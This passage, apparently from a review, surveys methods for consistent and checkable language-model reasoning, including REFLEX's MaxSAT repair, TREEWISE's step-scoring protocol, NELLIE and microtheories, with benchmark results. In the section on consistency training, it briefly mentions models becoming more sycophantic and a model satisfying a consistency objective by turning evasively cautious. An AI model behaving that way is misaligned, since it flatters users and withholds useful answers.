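1. It asks the model whether the statement is true, and records the verdict and the model's confidence in it.
2. It writes the statement's negation, such as "Spiders do not give live birth", using a small separate model, and then treats the negation as another statement to score and explain.
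3. It has the model write a set of premises for the statement and score the step that leads from them to the statement.
4. It goes through the same steps for each premise, down to a depth of five.

REFLEX puts all of this into one graph for the whole question, with more than 350 nodes on average. A contradiction between premises in different options' proofs can therefore change the result, whereas it has no effect in Entailer, which scores each option's proof separately.

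Unlike Entailer, REFLEX also keeps premises that the model rejects, since the verdicts on them may change later. It also finds reasons against an option, which Entailer's search lacked, by looking for premises that support the option's negation, such as "Spiders do not give live birth."

Three kinds of rule connect the statements.

- An *entailment rule* requires the conclusion of a step to be true if all of its premises are.
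- An *XOR rule*, short for "exclusive or", requires exactly one of a statement and its negation to be true.
- The *multiple-choice rule* requires at least one option to be true, and discourages accepting more than one.

REFLEX can violate any of these constraints for a penalty, except the requirement that at least one option be true, which has an infinite penalty. The requirement that at most one option be true has a finite penalty because some questions have several defensible answers and ask for the best one.

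### What the solver does

A satisfiability problem is the problem of deciding whether a set of conditions can all hold at once. Each condition, or *clause*, is a list of statements, some of them negated, at least one of which must be true. The rule "if P and Q, then C" becomes the clause "not P, or not Q, or C". When the clauses can't all hold, MaxSAT is the problem of finding the assignment of true and false to the statements that satisfies the most clauses. In *weighted* MaxSAT, each clause has a weight, and the aim is to minimise the total weight of the clauses that the assignment breaks.

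The model's own verdicts enter the problem as clauses too. If the model accepts P with a confidence of 0.9, the clause is just "P", and an assignment that makes P false pays 0.9. The total cost of an assignment is therefore

cost = Σ *c*ₛ + Σ *c*ᵣ

where the first sum covers the statements whose verdicts the assignment changes, and the second covers the rules that it breaks. Kassner and colleagues give each assignment a weight of *e*^(−cost) and a probability in proportion to that weight. The cheapest assignment thus has the highest weight and is the most probable. Their paper at one point describes the best assignment as the one with "minimum overall weight", but this is a slip, since what REFLEX minimises is the cost.

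In an invented example, the model accepts "A dolphin is a mammal" with a confidence of 0.9 and "Mammals breathe air" with 0.8. It also accepts, with 0.7, the rule that these two imply "A dolphin breathes air", but it gives that conclusion only 0.3 and so rejects it. Changing any one of these four judgments would remove the contradiction.

| Repair | Cost | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Reject "A dolphin is a mammal" | 0.9 | 0.41 |
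| Reject "Mammals breathe air" | 0.8 | 0.45 |
| Break the rule | 0.7 | 0.50 |
| Accept "A dolphin breathes air" | 0.3 | 0.74 |

Any other assignment combines several of these changes and has a higher total penalty. The solver labels the conclusion true because the model's confidence in rejecting it was lower than its confidence in any of its other judgments.

A real graph contains more than one rule, and its other beliefs and rules can change the outcome. Suppose the model also accepts "A dolphin does not breathe air" with a confidence of 0.5. Accepting the conclusion now means rejecting its negation as well, for a total penalty of 0.8. Breaking the rule has a penalty of only 0.7, so the solver breaks it and the false verdict stands. Now add a second argument, from "A dolphin has lungs" and "Animals with lungs breathe air", with a penalty of 0.7 for its rule and 0.9 for each premise. To keep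 rejecting the conclusion, the solver would have to break both rules, for a total penalty of 1.4. Accepting the conclusion still has a penalty of 0.8, so the solver accepts it.

In this way, several middling arguments can outweigh a correct verdict. Macaw correctly rejected "A rat is a cat", but other beliefs, such as that rats catch mice and have tails, weakly suggested that rats are cats. Together, these beliefs outweighed a strong constraint to the contrary, so BeliefBank's solver concluded that a rat is a cat.

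The outcome depends on the relative penalties for breaking different kinds of rule, which Kassner and colleagues set by tuning. As their settings are described, breaking an XOR rule adds a penalty of 1.1, while changing a single verdict never adds more than 1, so rejecting one of two contradictory statements usually gives a lower total penalty than keeping both. They drop an XOR rule if the model's scores for the statement and its negation differ by 0.3 or less. This is meant for cases where the model is unsure, but taken literally it would also cover the most blatant contradictions, where the model accepts both statements with equally high confidence.

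The solver finds the best assignment in under a millisecond. Building the graph takes most of the time, because each call to the model takes about two seconds. Kassner and colleagues estimate that each question takes about ten seconds if the calls run in parallel, or several minutes if they run one after another.

### The melting ice

The puddle example comes from a question about heating ice, with three options: it changes the ice's chemical make-up, leaves a puddle, or makes the ice even colder. The model rejected all three. It also rejected "Heating ice will not leave a puddle", so it rejected both the second option and its negation.

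Changing only the verdict on "Heating ice will leave a puddle" to true resolves all of these conflicts. The conclusion implied by the two premises about melting is then true, exactly one of the statement and its negation is true, and the question has an answer. The solver found that this repair had the lowest total penalty, and REFLEX answered correctly.

REFLEX makes the repair outside the language model, which would still reject the sentence about the puddle if asked again. The finished proof is therefore still not truthful at its root. It is faithful to the system, because REFLEX chooses its answer from the repaired graph, but Kassner and colleagues make no claim about the reasoning inside the model. REFLEX also builds a new graph for every question, so it could accept a statement while answering one question and reject it while answering the next. Kassner and colleagues leave keeping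 one graph across questions to future work.

### Consistency and accuracy

Kassner and colleagues define consistency as the share of *applicable* rules that hold. A rule is applicable if the system accepts all of its premises, and it is violated if the system nevertheless rejects its conclusion:

consistency = 1 − (violated rules ÷ applicable rules)

The REFLEX evaluation used 339 questions from EntailmentBank, 500 from OBQA and 784 from QuaRTz, with no task-specific training on any of the three datasets. The baseline for accuracy is the same model's direct answers.

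| | Consistency before | Consistency after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 87.0% | 96.1% | 79.4% | 79.9% |
| OBQA | 88.2% | 95.9% | 74.0% | 75.0% |
| QuaRTz | 85.7% | 96.6% | 80.2% | 80.0% |

Before repair, the model violated 12 to 14% of applicable rules on science questions that it mostly answered correctly. In each case, it accepted the premises but rejected the conclusion that was supposed to follow from them. If the model normally derived its verdict on an answer from its verdicts on the premises, such violations should be rare. A plausible set of premises that the model accepts is therefore weak evidence of whether it will accept the conclusion.

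Not every violation counted in that figure is a failure to draw a conclusion. The published procedure adds a rule to the graph however low its entailment score, and the measure has no minimum score either. Rejecting the conclusion of a bad step is not an error, but the measure would still count it as a violation.

Some of the violations may also have nothing to do with entailment steps. Kassner and colleagues repeated the repair on EntailmentBank's development questions, a separate set, leaving out one kind of rule at a time. Consistency was 87.5% before repair and 96.1% after the full repair. It reached 95.8% without the multiple-choice rule, 93.8% without the entailment rules and 90.4% without the XOR rules. The solver thus removed half of the violations without the entailment rules, which would be strange if the measure counted only those rules. Most likely it includes the XOR rules too,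 since they can also take an if-then form. In that case, some of the original violations are cases where the model gave the same verdict on a statement and on its negation, which is inconsistent but doesn't show that the model failed to follow an argument.

The rise to about 96% is less informative, because the solver is designed to reduce the total penalty for broken rules and the score counts broken rules, so any working solver would raise it. The solver can repair a broken rule by accepting its conclusion or by rejecting a premise, since a rule with a rejected premise no longer applies. The remaining 4% or so are rules for which breaking them carried a smaller penalty than satisfying them. REFLEX deletes these rules before it presents the graph, so the graph that a user sees is perfectly consistent.

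Accuracy is a fairer test, because the solver isn't given the correct answers, and it hardly changed. With the repairs, the system answered about two more questions correctly on EntailmentBank and five more on OBQA, but two fewer on QuaRTz. On the development questions that Kassner and colleagues used for tuning, accuracy had risen from 78.6% to 81.8%, but most of that gain disappeared on new questions. The repairs therefore did no measurable harm overall, and the system can show a consistent set of statements that supports its answer.

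BeliefBank's repairs raised accuracy a lot and REFLEX's did not, probably because BeliefBank's constraints brought in outside knowledge, most of it true. REFLEX's rules come from the same model as the beliefs, so the solver can only use one part of the model's knowledge to correct another. If the model is confidently wrong, the repair will spread the mistake.

This happened with a question about which type of water reservoir could always provide fresh water. The model was confident in two false statements, that a river delta is a kind of reservoir and that a reservoir could always provide fresh water. It had correctly rejected the statement that deltas could always provide fresh water, but the solver reversed that judgment to make it consistent with the two false beliefs.

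Kassner and colleagues read 50 EntailmentBank questions that REFLEX got wrong and found false beliefs of this kind in about 30%. In about another 30%, the graph lacked a rule that the correct answer needed. For a question about which organ a human cannot survive losing, REFLEX chose a lung over the liver because it had never generated the rule that a person with two lungs can live with one. Bad rules accounted for about 10%. For example, the model accepted that if some people don't mind not moving for an hour, and breathing is a kind of movement, then some people don't mind not breathing for an hour. Ambiguous statements accounted for about another 10%, and questions with several valid answers, such as whether oxygen or water could fill a beach ball, for about 10% more.

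A solver can do little about a missing rule because it selects only from the statements and rules in the graph it receives. It cannot detect a better argument that lies outside that graph.

### Inconsistency in newer models

There seems to be no published run of REFLEX on a model from 2025 or 2026, but related experiments suggest that models newer than T5 still contradict themselves. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested several commercial models on 350 families of logical questions, each made up of a base question and its reformulations. GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the base questions correctly but was consistent across only 60.3% of the families. It had the most trouble with the contrapositive, which turns "if P then Q" into "if not Q then not P". With more reasoning before each answer, its consistency rose to 85.4%. The larger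 GPT-5.4 stayed at 86.6% with or without the extra reasoning, and the most consistent model, o4-mini, reached 96.9%.

When a model's direct verdict disagrees with its argument, it isn't obvious which to trust. *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (2026) compares models' direct verdicts on the risk of bias in medical studies with the verdicts that expert rules derive from the models' more specific judgements. In four of the five domains, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were right more often when they gave the verdict directly. In the first domain, GPT-5.1's direct verdict was right and the derived one wrong in 183 cases, and the reverse happened in only 18. In the second domain, the derived verdict did better, with 196 cases in its favour and 91 in favour of the direct one. A system that always trusted the same source would therefore do badly in at least one domain. REFLEX's method of weighing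 confidences could handle both kinds of domain, but only if the model is less confident where it is more often wrong.

In *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026) applied a solver to newer open-weight models, including DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. Each of their 390 test cases is a short file of facts and rules with several connected questions, and the model must say whether each queried statement is entailed, contradicted or left open. After each answer, their system translates it into a logical formula and checks whether all the answers so far can be true together with the file. If not, the solver finds a set of conflicting answers, and the model can revise its latest answer or, if that fails, withdraw an earlier one.

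The share of cases in which all the answers were compatible rose from 0.56 to 0.94. Most of the gain came from checking, and repair added 5 to 10 percentage points. The gain did not come from answering "unknown" more often, which would have been an easy way to avoid contradictions. The accuracy of individual answers changed little, as in REFLEX. Each case supplies its own facts, so the system never has to reject one, and the results don't show how well a solver would resolve contradictions among a model's own beliefs.

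*Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026) is closer to REFLEX because it works with ordinary sentences. It takes a set of claims, such as those retrieved from several documents, finds the smallest groups that conflict, and deletes as few claims as possible to resolve every conflict. Deleting a claim is more cautious than reversing it. If "A delta is a reservoir" conflicts with other sentences, this method can drop it without asserting that a delta isn't a reservoir. A language model judges which claims are compatible, so the quality of the repair depends on the accuracy of those judgements.

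### Training the model to be consistent

All of these systems leave the language model as it is and correct its answers afterwards. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue for training consistency into the model instead. Ordinary training scores each response separately, so it can't penalise two responses that are each plausible but incompatible. They propose a function φ that scores a whole set of related inputs and responses, for example 0 if the responses are consistent and −1 if they aren't. In one version, training would maximise

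ℒ(θ) + λ · E[φ]

where θ stands for the model's parameters, ℒ is the usual training objective, E[φ] is the average consistency score of the model's responses, and λ sets how much consistency counts. Another approach has the model answer sets of related questions, keeps the sets that pass a consistency check, and trains the model further on those. Pres and colleagues place REFLEX among methods that enforce consistency when the model answers, which suits all-or-nothing requirements that ordinary training can't easily handle.

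One existing system, *LoCo-LMs* (2025), trains a model so that its beliefs are more likely to satisfy a given set of logical constraints, according to the summary in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025). If such training worked on the ice question, the model would accept the puddle when asked, and nothing outside the model would have to change its answer.

Specifying the right φ can be difficult. For factual consistency, Pres and colleagues suggest that if two statements contradict each other, the model should judge one true and the other false. This works for a statement and its negation, but not for "The sky is green" and "The sky is red", which contradict each other and are both false. REFLEX avoids this mistake by using separate rules for negations and rival answers.

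Pres and colleagues respond to the general form of this worry by arguing that checking whether two responses are consistent is easier than producing consistent ones, and that language models can do the checking. They also acknowledge that a model could satisfy φ by becoming so cautious that it never says anything it might contradict, so they would combine consistency with training for helpful and specific answers. A harder problem is that answers can agree with each other and still be wrong, as the answers about river deltas were. Pres and colleagues cite an experiment in which consistency training made models more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with whatever the user believes.

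## TREEWISE: stricter tests of whether each step is valid

Entailer and REFLEX both rely on a model's own judgment of whether premises imply a conclusion, and both accept bad steps. A bad step can still lead to a correct answer, and a system scored only on its answers gets full credit for it. For example, a proof could conclude that a suit of armor conducts electricity from "Armor is made of metal" and "Metal conducts heat". All three sentences are true, but the premises don't mention electricity. Another proof could use the premise "Electricity can flow through a suit of armor", which only restates the conclusion.

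Training a model to reject such steps requires a definition of a good step. In 2024, Weir and colleagues wrote a detailed protocol for scoring steps, trained a classifier to apply it, and used the classifier as a filter in TREEWISE, a new system that searches for proofs.

### The trouble with yes or no

Earlier datasets had one label per step, valid or invalid. Tafjord and colleagues collected such labels for the proofs that Entailer wrote, and Clark, Dalvi Mishra and Tafjord (2023), in *BaRDa*, collected them for about 24,400 steps written by GPT-3. Weir and colleagues found a raw agreement rate of 0.70 for the Entailer labels and 0.61 for the GPT-3 labels.

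A step that Clark and colleagues mention shows why people disagree: "If Plutonium is not fissile and Plutonium is radioactive then plutonium is dangerous." Someone who asks whether the conclusion is reasonable, given the premises, will probably accept the step, because radioactive things are usually dangerous. But someone who expects every premise to contribute will reject it, because not being fissile is no reason to think that plutonium is dangerous. The instructions asked only whether the reasoning went wrong, so each worker had to choose a standard. The workers mostly chose "valid", and Weir and colleagues found redundant, irrelevant or fallacious premises in many of the steps labelled this way.

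Clark and colleagues dealt with the noise by keeping the crowd-labelled steps on which workers agreed most. They combined these with 500 steps from EntailmentBank to make BaRDa, a set of 3,000 steps for measuring two abilities. *Factual accuracy* is how often a model correctly judges whether a statement is true. *Reasoning accuracy* is how often it correctly judges whether a conclusion would follow if the premises were true. To separate the two, BaRDa includes valid steps with false premises, such as "magnets can pick up wooden objects, so magnets can pick up pencils".

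The 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 87.1% for factual accuracy and 79.2% for reasoning. When every statement in a step was true, it judged 92.1% of valid steps correctly but only 42.1% of invalid ones, like the one about armor and heat. It accepted the rest of the invalid steps as valid. This is a serious weakness in a proof checker, since a bad proof of a right answer can easily consist of true statements.

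BaRDa also shows that a model can score high on consistency by accepting nearly every statement, including the conclusions. The smallest model tested, GPT-3 curie, did this and had the highest consistency, 98.1%, on the same kind of measure that Kassner and colleagues used for REFLEX.

### Four scores for each step

The TREEWISE protocol comes from informal logic, the study of arguments in everyday language. In 1977 Ralph Johnson and J. Anthony Blair proposed judging arguments by their relevance, acceptability and sufficiency instead of by strict deductive validity. Weir and colleagues turned these three criteria into scores from 1 to 5 and added a score for redundancy.

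- *Relevance* is how much difference the truth of a premise makes to the conclusion. "Birds have wings" is more relevant to "Birds can fly" than "The Earth has oxygen" is, although birds do need oxygen.
- *Acceptability* is whether the audience should accept the premise. For science questions, the annotators scored this as factuality. They left it out for questions about obscure facts, such as an actor's year of birth, which readers can't be expected to know.
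- *Redundancy* is whether the premise adds anything to the other premises. A score of 5 means that its information is entirely new, and 1 means that it repeats another premise.
- *Sufficiency* is whether the premises together give enough reason to believe the conclusion. A step passes if it scores 4 or 5.

More than thirty checks connect the scores. A premise that essentially restates the conclusion normally limits the sufficiency score to 2, so many of Entailer's near-tautologies would fail. An argument can still score 4 if it leaves out something a ten-year-old would fill in, but it can score at most 3 if a ten-year-old would not think of the missing piece.

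A false premise also caps the sufficiency score at 3, even if the step is otherwise perfect. Entailer's proof about the six-legged rabbit would therefore fail, although its step is valid. For science questions, sufficiency combines the truth of the premises with the validity of the step, while Entailer's labels and BaRDa keep the two separate. Combining them makes sense for a filter, since a search gains little by pursuing false premises, but a low score alone doesn't show whether the model reasoned badly or got a fact wrong.

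One annotated example is about how the Grand Canyon became so wide. The possible answers are folding, erosion, deposition and sedimentation, and the hypothesis is that erosion best explains the canyon's width.

| Premise | Factuality | Relevance | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes in the Grand Canyon's landscape include becoming wider. | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Erosion is one of the processes that can change a landscape. | 5 | 5 | 5 |
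| The Grand Canyon is a landscape. | 5 | 3 | 5 |

Every premise is true, but the step gets only 2 for sufficiency. The premises don't connect erosion with *widening*. Deposition can change a landscape too, so the same argument would support a wrong answer equally well. This gap alone would limit the score to 3, but the third premise also contributes very little, and the two flaws together limit it to 2.

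The annotation's explanatory note treats the third premise as redundant, but the redundancy score of 5 means the premise is completely new information. The step fails either way because of the missing link.

### What the annotators found

Four of the researchers used the protocol to score about 1,000 *decompositions*, which are sets of two or three premises proposed to support a hypothesis. GPT-4 and ChatGPT had written them during searches for proofs. About a quarter were for science questions from ARC, and the rest were for questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from Wikipedia. The scored decompositions make up a dataset called RDTE (Recognizing Decompositional Textual Entailment).

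Only 27% of the decompositions passed. At least one premise was irrelevant in 49% of them, and at least one was redundant in 36%. Among those scored for factuality, 28% had a false premise. The pass rate doesn't measure how often these models argue well for right answers, because the researchers deliberately included arguments for wrong ones. None of the arguments for wrong science answers passed, and none should have, because a valid step from true premises leads to a true conclusion.

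Annotators agreed more often than in the earlier Entailer and GPT-3 datasets. Raw agreement was 0.79, compared with 0.70 and 0.61. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and ranges from 0 at chance level to 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.53, compared with 0.34 and 0.31.

Alpha is the safer comparison. If 0.61 were the share of pairs of workers who gave the same yes-or-no label, alpha could not be above about 0.22, so the raw figure for the GPT-3 data must measure something else. It may be the share of steps on which all three workers agreed, which is harder to achieve than agreement between RDTE's two annotators. RDTE's higher alpha may also be due partly to its annotators, who wrote the rules and practised on examples together, whereas the earlier labels came from crowdworkers with brief instructions. Giving the full protocol to crowdworkers would have separated the effect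 of the protocol from that of the annotators.

### Teaching a small model to be strict

A search can call its filter hundreds of times per question, so GPT-4 was too slow and expensive to use as the filter. Weir and colleagues instead had GPT-4 apply the protocol to about 24,000 decompositions in each of the two domains, then trained smaller models to imitate its judgments, a technique called knowledge distillation. One of the smaller models was RoBERTa, a language model often used as a classifier.

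They compared classifiers by their F₀.₅ score. *Precision* (*P*) is the share of accepted steps that are good, and *recall* (*R*) is the share of good steps that the classifier accepts. The F₀.₅ score combines them but gives more importance to precision:

F₀.₅ = 1.25 × *P* × *R* ÷ (0.25 × *P* + *R*)

Precision matters more than recall because the search can often find another good step if it rejects one, but accepting a bad step can lead it into a whole branch of worthless premises.

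| Classifier | ARC | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Entailer-11B | 48 | 38 |
| GPT-4 with BaRDa's instructions | 44 | 48 |
| GPT-4 with the RDTE protocol and examples | 59 | 53 |
| RoBERTa trained on GPT-4's judgments | 66 | 56 |

If 27% of steps are good, accepting every step would score about 32, so Entailer's scorer is only a moderate improvement on having no filter. RoBERTa is better, but on the science steps, about a third of those it accepted were bad (68% precision), and it rejected 43% of the good ones (57% recall). GPT-4, using the prompt that produced RoBERTa's training data, which had the protocol but no examples, had the same recall and 59% precision. RoBERTa may have done better than GPT-4 because training on thousands of judgments averaged out some of GPT-4's individual mistakes.

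RDTE and BaRDa also define "valid" differently, so a validity rate is hard to interpret without knowing which rules were used. GPT-4 accepted 85% of the steps that BaRDa counts as valid when it followed BaRDa's own instructions, but only 31% when it applied the RDTE protocol without examples.

These tests used versions of GPT-4 and ChatGPT from June and November 2023. No RDTE scores seem to be available for models from 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear how well a current model would apply the protocol, or whether it would still need one.

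### Finding the leaves in a corpus

TREEWISE is based on an earlier system, *NELLIE* (Weir, Clark and Van Durme, 2022), which responds to the objection that a model's explanations may include things it has made up. NELLIE requires each branch of a proof to end at a statement supported by the question itself or by a *corpus*, a fixed collection of text, whereas Entailer lets a branch end at any premise the model accepts. NELLIE's main experiments used WorldTree, a corpus of about 9,000 science facts.

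For each hypothesis, NELLIE first looks for a fact in the corpus that entails it. If there is none, a 3-billion-parameter T5 model writes pairs of premises. To steer these toward the corpus, NELLIE sometimes retrieves a fact and has the model write only the second premise, or gives the model a sentence pattern common in WorldTree, such as "… is a kind of …". It discards pairs that fail its entailment checks or contain a premise that the model itself rates below 0.5, then repeats the process on the remaining premises. A tree's score is the lowest score in it, not the product of its scores, so extra premises don't lower it if they are all strong.

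The corpus requirement makes the search much harder. Entailer considers at most a couple of dozen decompositions, while NELLIE may need to consider hundreds or thousands to find one with every leaf in the corpus. NELLIE still answered 71.4% of EntailmentBank's questions correctly, compared with 73.2% for the much larger Entailer-11B. When NELLIE failed, it was most often because it found no proof of the right answer.

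True leaves did not guarantee a good proof. NELLIE "proved" that cutting wood with a saw requires light from the premises that a saw is used for cutting wood and that "saw requires light". It had derived the second premise from the fact that seeing requires light, apparently confusing the tool with the past tense of "see". Weir and colleagues read 50 of the trees NELLIE had built for correct answers and found 39 fully acceptable. Most of the others left something out at one step.

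NELLIE needed a clean list of facts and training data for each domain. TREEWISE prompts ChatGPT instead of using specially trained generators, and can search ordinary text such as Wikipedia. For each hypothesis, it does the following.

1. It retrieves up to 30 passages and tests whether any of them entails the hypothesis. If one does, the hypothesis becomes a leaf.
2. It checks whether it has already worked on a paraphrase of the hypothesis, and if so reuses that work.
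3. It has ChatGPT infer simple statements from the passages. This is a small amount of forward chaining inside a backward search.
4. It has ChatGPT write about 40 decompositions, some of them using these statements.
5. It merges decompositions that mean the same thing.
6. It applies the entailment filters and discards decompositions that fail.
7. It treats each remaining premise as a new hypothesis.

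The search ends when TREEWISE has expanded 80 statements, or earlier if it has a proof that no open branch could beat. As in Entailer, the system chooses the answer option with the best proof, so the proof faithfully reflects how it chose the answer.

In the paperclip example, a passage on stationery might support "A paperclip is a piece of steel wire", but there may be no passage that mentions magnets and paperclips together. TREEWISE would then have to break up the hypothesis, and the filter would have to reject decompositions such as "A paperclip is small" and "Magnets can pick up small things".

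### Results with the stricter filter

Weir and colleagues ran TREEWISE with two sets of filters. The stricter set consisted of ChatGPT and RoBERTa models trained on GPT-4's RDTE judgments. The looser set consisted of an ordinary ChatGPT prompted with examples and NELLIE's RoBERTa filter. The comparison therefore doesn't show how TREEWISE would do without any filters. The test used 340 EntailmentBank questions, with either WorldTree or Wikipedia as the corpus, and 419 HotpotQA questions.

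| Questions and corpus | Accuracy, looser | Accuracy, stricter | Tree integrity, looser | Tree integrity, stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank, WorldTree | 72.8% | 79.2% | 71.6 | 75.2 |
| EntailmentBank, Wikipedia | 69.0% | 73.2% | 71.9 | 74.7 |
| HotpotQA, Wikipedia | 46.1% | 51.3% | 62.9 | 66.6 |

The accuracy gains amount to about 22, 14 and 22 questions. A likely reason is that wrong answers often depend on bad steps, and filtering out those steps leaves fewer convincing proofs of wrong answers. Unlike REFLEX, TREEWISE could also use a corpus and a classifier trained on a stronger model's judgments.

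The stricter filter mattered most in the comparison on HotpotQA, where TREEWISE beat a much simpler program only with this filter. That program retrieves facts and writes a tree one step at a time, without a systematic search, and it scored 49.4% with ordinary ChatGPT judging its trees.

*Tree integrity* is weaker evidence than accuracy, because GPT-4 both scored the trees and produced the judgments used to train the stricter filter. The filter could therefore raise integrity by matching GPT-4's judgments, including its mistakes. Accuracy is measured against answer keys, which don't depend on how GPT-4 judges the proofs. To measure integrity, GPT-4 scored every step by the RDTE protocol, and each tree received its lowest step score. The correlation between GPT-4's scores and human scores was 0.61 for ARC and 0.44 for HotpotQA. A better test would have been to have people judge the trees without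 knowing which filter had produced them.

Requiring a proof also seems to have lowered accuracy somewhat. *BONSAI* (Sanders and Van Durme, 2025) later listed a score of 88.7% for GPT-3.5, the model family behind ChatGPT, when it answered ARC questions directly and without a corpus. TREEWISE's best score was 79.2%. The two scores come from different samples of questions, so they are only roughly comparable, but the gap is larger than any loss that Tafjord and colleagues found with Entailer.

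BONSAI recovers most of that accuracy by relaxing what counts as a proof. It breaks a hypothesis into smaller claims, retrieves evidence for each and has GPT-4o estimate how likely the claim is. It reached 87.7% on EntailmentBank questions, but Sanders and Van Durme acknowledge that it gives up some of TREEWISE's ability to prove entailment systematically. When GPT-4o also read the claims and their scores and chose the answer, accuracy rose to 95.6%, close to the 96.0% that GPT-4o scored on ARC without a tree. In that version the tree no longer shows how the system selected its answer, because GPT-4o makes the final decision internally.

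### What a leaf from a corpus shows

In later work on microtheories, Weir and colleagues call an answer *grounded* if a tree derives it from texts in a corpus, and they call the tree's leaves an *argumentative basis* for accepting it. An answer can have several such bases, so a grounded tree shows one way to support it. A reader can check the leaves against their sources without trusting the model.

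With a corpus, the false premise in Entailer's proof about desert plants could become a leaf only if a passage supported it or the classifier mislabeled a passage as supporting it. This protects the user better from false premises, but it also makes the user less likely to discover that the model holds this false belief.

Even in a grounded proof, the model proposes the premises, and models check both the steps and whether a passage supports a leaf. NELLIE also queries its model about the premises it generates. TREEWISE has no separate check of this kind, although its science filter learned to penalise premises that look false. A TREEWISE proof can therefore be well sourced but not truthful in Entailer's sense, because the model might propose a leaf and still answer no when asked about it.

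Failing to find a proof is also harder to interpret, because the hypothesis may be false, the corpus may lack a needed fact, or the search may have stopped too early. A NELLIE experiment shows how much the corpus matters. Weir and colleagues tested the system on OBQA, whose questions need everyday facts that WorldTree lacks, such as that a suit of armor is made of metal. When they added a collection of those facts to the corpus without retraining the model, accuracy rose by 11 to 12 percentage points, although the model's beliefs had not changed.

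## Microtheories: one set of facts behind many answers

Entailer, REFLEX and TREEWISE build a new proof or graph for every question. If the proof of one answer uses "A magnet pulls on things that contain iron", a reader can't tell from it whether the same statement supports the model's other answers about magnets. A *microtheory* is a short list of general statements, drawn from a model, that together entail the answers to many questions on a topic. In *From Models to Microtheories*, Weir and colleagues present such a list as the model's core knowledge of the topic, which a person can read in one place.

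The term "microtheory" comes from formal logic, where people building large logical knowledge bases around 1990 used it for a small, self-contained set of statements that share the same assumptions. WorldTree, the corpus of science facts behind EntailmentBank and NELLIE, is a handmade equivalent in ordinary English, and it was expensive to produce. Weir and colleagues wanted to automate that work by drawing the facts from a model.

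### From exam questions to a list of facts

A topic here is whatever a set of questions is about. The researchers used 854 school science questions from ARC on nine topics, such as plant growth. They also used 641 questions from MedQA, which come from the US medical licensing exam, on four topics, such as the effects of smoking. They kept another 249 science and 186 medical questions on the same topics for testing.

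1. GPT-4 receives a question with all its answer options. The prompt tells it to list at least six facts that it believes to be true and that would help to settle the question, then to choose an option and prove it from those facts. The researchers throw the proof away and keep the facts.
2. GPT-4 labels each fact as general or as tied to the question's particulars ("the man is running"), and only the general ones stay.
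3. A program that compares sentences by meaning removes near-paraphrases.
4. A classifier looks for pairs in which one fact entails the other, and the entailed fact goes. With "Metals conduct electricity" on the list, for instance, "Iron conducts electricity" could be dropped.
5. TREEWISE tries to prove the correct answer to each training question from the remaining facts. It records every set of leaves that works.
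6. A selection rule picks the *n* most useful facts, with *n* between 25 and 1,000 in the experiments.

The correct answers first come in at the fifth step. In the first, GPT-4 has to decide for itself which option is right.

### Three selection rules

Removing paraphrases still leaves facts that serve the same purpose in different words. For example, one fact from the physics questions is that force equals mass times acceleration, and another adds only that an object's mass determines how much force a given acceleration takes. A short list shouldn't include both if that pushes out a fact needed for other questions.

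Weir and colleagues tried three rules. The *usage* rule takes the facts that appear in proofs of the most answers. The *question coverage* rule takes the set that completes a proof for as many answers as possible. The *partial coverage* rule also gives credit for parts of a proof. If *M* is the chosen set and *L*ⱼₖ is the *k*th set of leaves that proves answer *j*, it maximises

Σⱼ maxₖ ( |*M* ∩ *L*ⱼₖ| ÷ |*L*ⱼₖ| )

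which adds up, over all the answers, the largest fraction of any one proof's leaves that the list contains.

An invented example with five answers and room for only two facts shows how the rules can disagree.

| Answer | Facts that prove it |
|---|---|
| A magnet can pick up a paperclip. | "Magnets attract iron" *or* "Magnets pick up things that contain iron", with "A paperclip contains iron" |
| A magnet can pick up a nail. | Either magnet fact, with "A nail contains iron" |
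| A magnet can pick up a needle. | Either magnet fact, with "A needle contains iron" |
| A copper wire can carry a current. | "Copper conducts electricity" |
| A penny can carry a current. | "Copper conducts electricity", with "A penny is made of copper" |

The usage rule picks the two magnet facts, because each appears in proofs of three answers and no other fact appears in more than two. This wastes one of the two places and completes no proof. Question coverage picks the two copper facts, which complete the proofs for the wire and the penny but contribute nothing to the magnet proofs. Partial coverage picks one magnet fact and "Copper conducts electricity". These complete only the proof for the wire, but they supply half of each of the other four. Their total is 3, compared with 2 for the copper pair and 1.5 for the magnet pair.

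Partial coverage makes sense if the missing halves are available elsewhere. No short list could include what every household object is made of, so Weir and colleagues always pair a microtheory with a large corpus, which should supply facts like the one about the needle.

### How often the facts recur

| | Science | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| General facts from GPT-4 | 20,561 | 16,722 |
| Left after removing paraphrases and entailed facts | 8,722 | 10,908 |
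| Training answers with a proof | 744 of 854 | 562 of 641 |
| Fewest facts that cover all those answers | 800 | 890 |

About 5,000 of the 8,722 science facts never appeared in a proof, partly because the prompt showed GPT-4 an example of listing far more facts than were used. One of its worked examples lists 25 facts for a question about testing the hardness of a mineral and uses four of them.

The last row of the table gives less support to the idea of a compact theory. Covering 744 science answers took 800 facts, or slightly more than one per answer, and medicine needed about 1.6 per answer. Most of the science facts were much narrower than a general principle, but a few dozen recurred in more than ten questions each, including that the Earth turns on its axis once every 24 hours (22 questions) and that the tilt of the axis causes the seasons (20).

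The search may understate how many answers a single law can support, because it went only two levels deep on the science training questions. Weir and colleagues noticed that it used separate versions of Newton's second law for separate questions, though "force equals mass times acceleration" could in theory have served for all of them. Deriving each answer from that general law would have needed longer chains. Which facts count as core therefore depends on the proof engine as well as on GPT-4.

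The two most used facts in the medical list describe particular patients, and the second step should have removed them. The first, which appeared in proofs for 45 questions, begins "The severe smoker with an estimated 40 pack-year history", and the second is about "the man's history of long-term smoking". Nine of the ten most used medical facts concern smoking or the lung disease it causes, because smoking was the largest topic in the training questions.

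### Gains in grounding and accuracy

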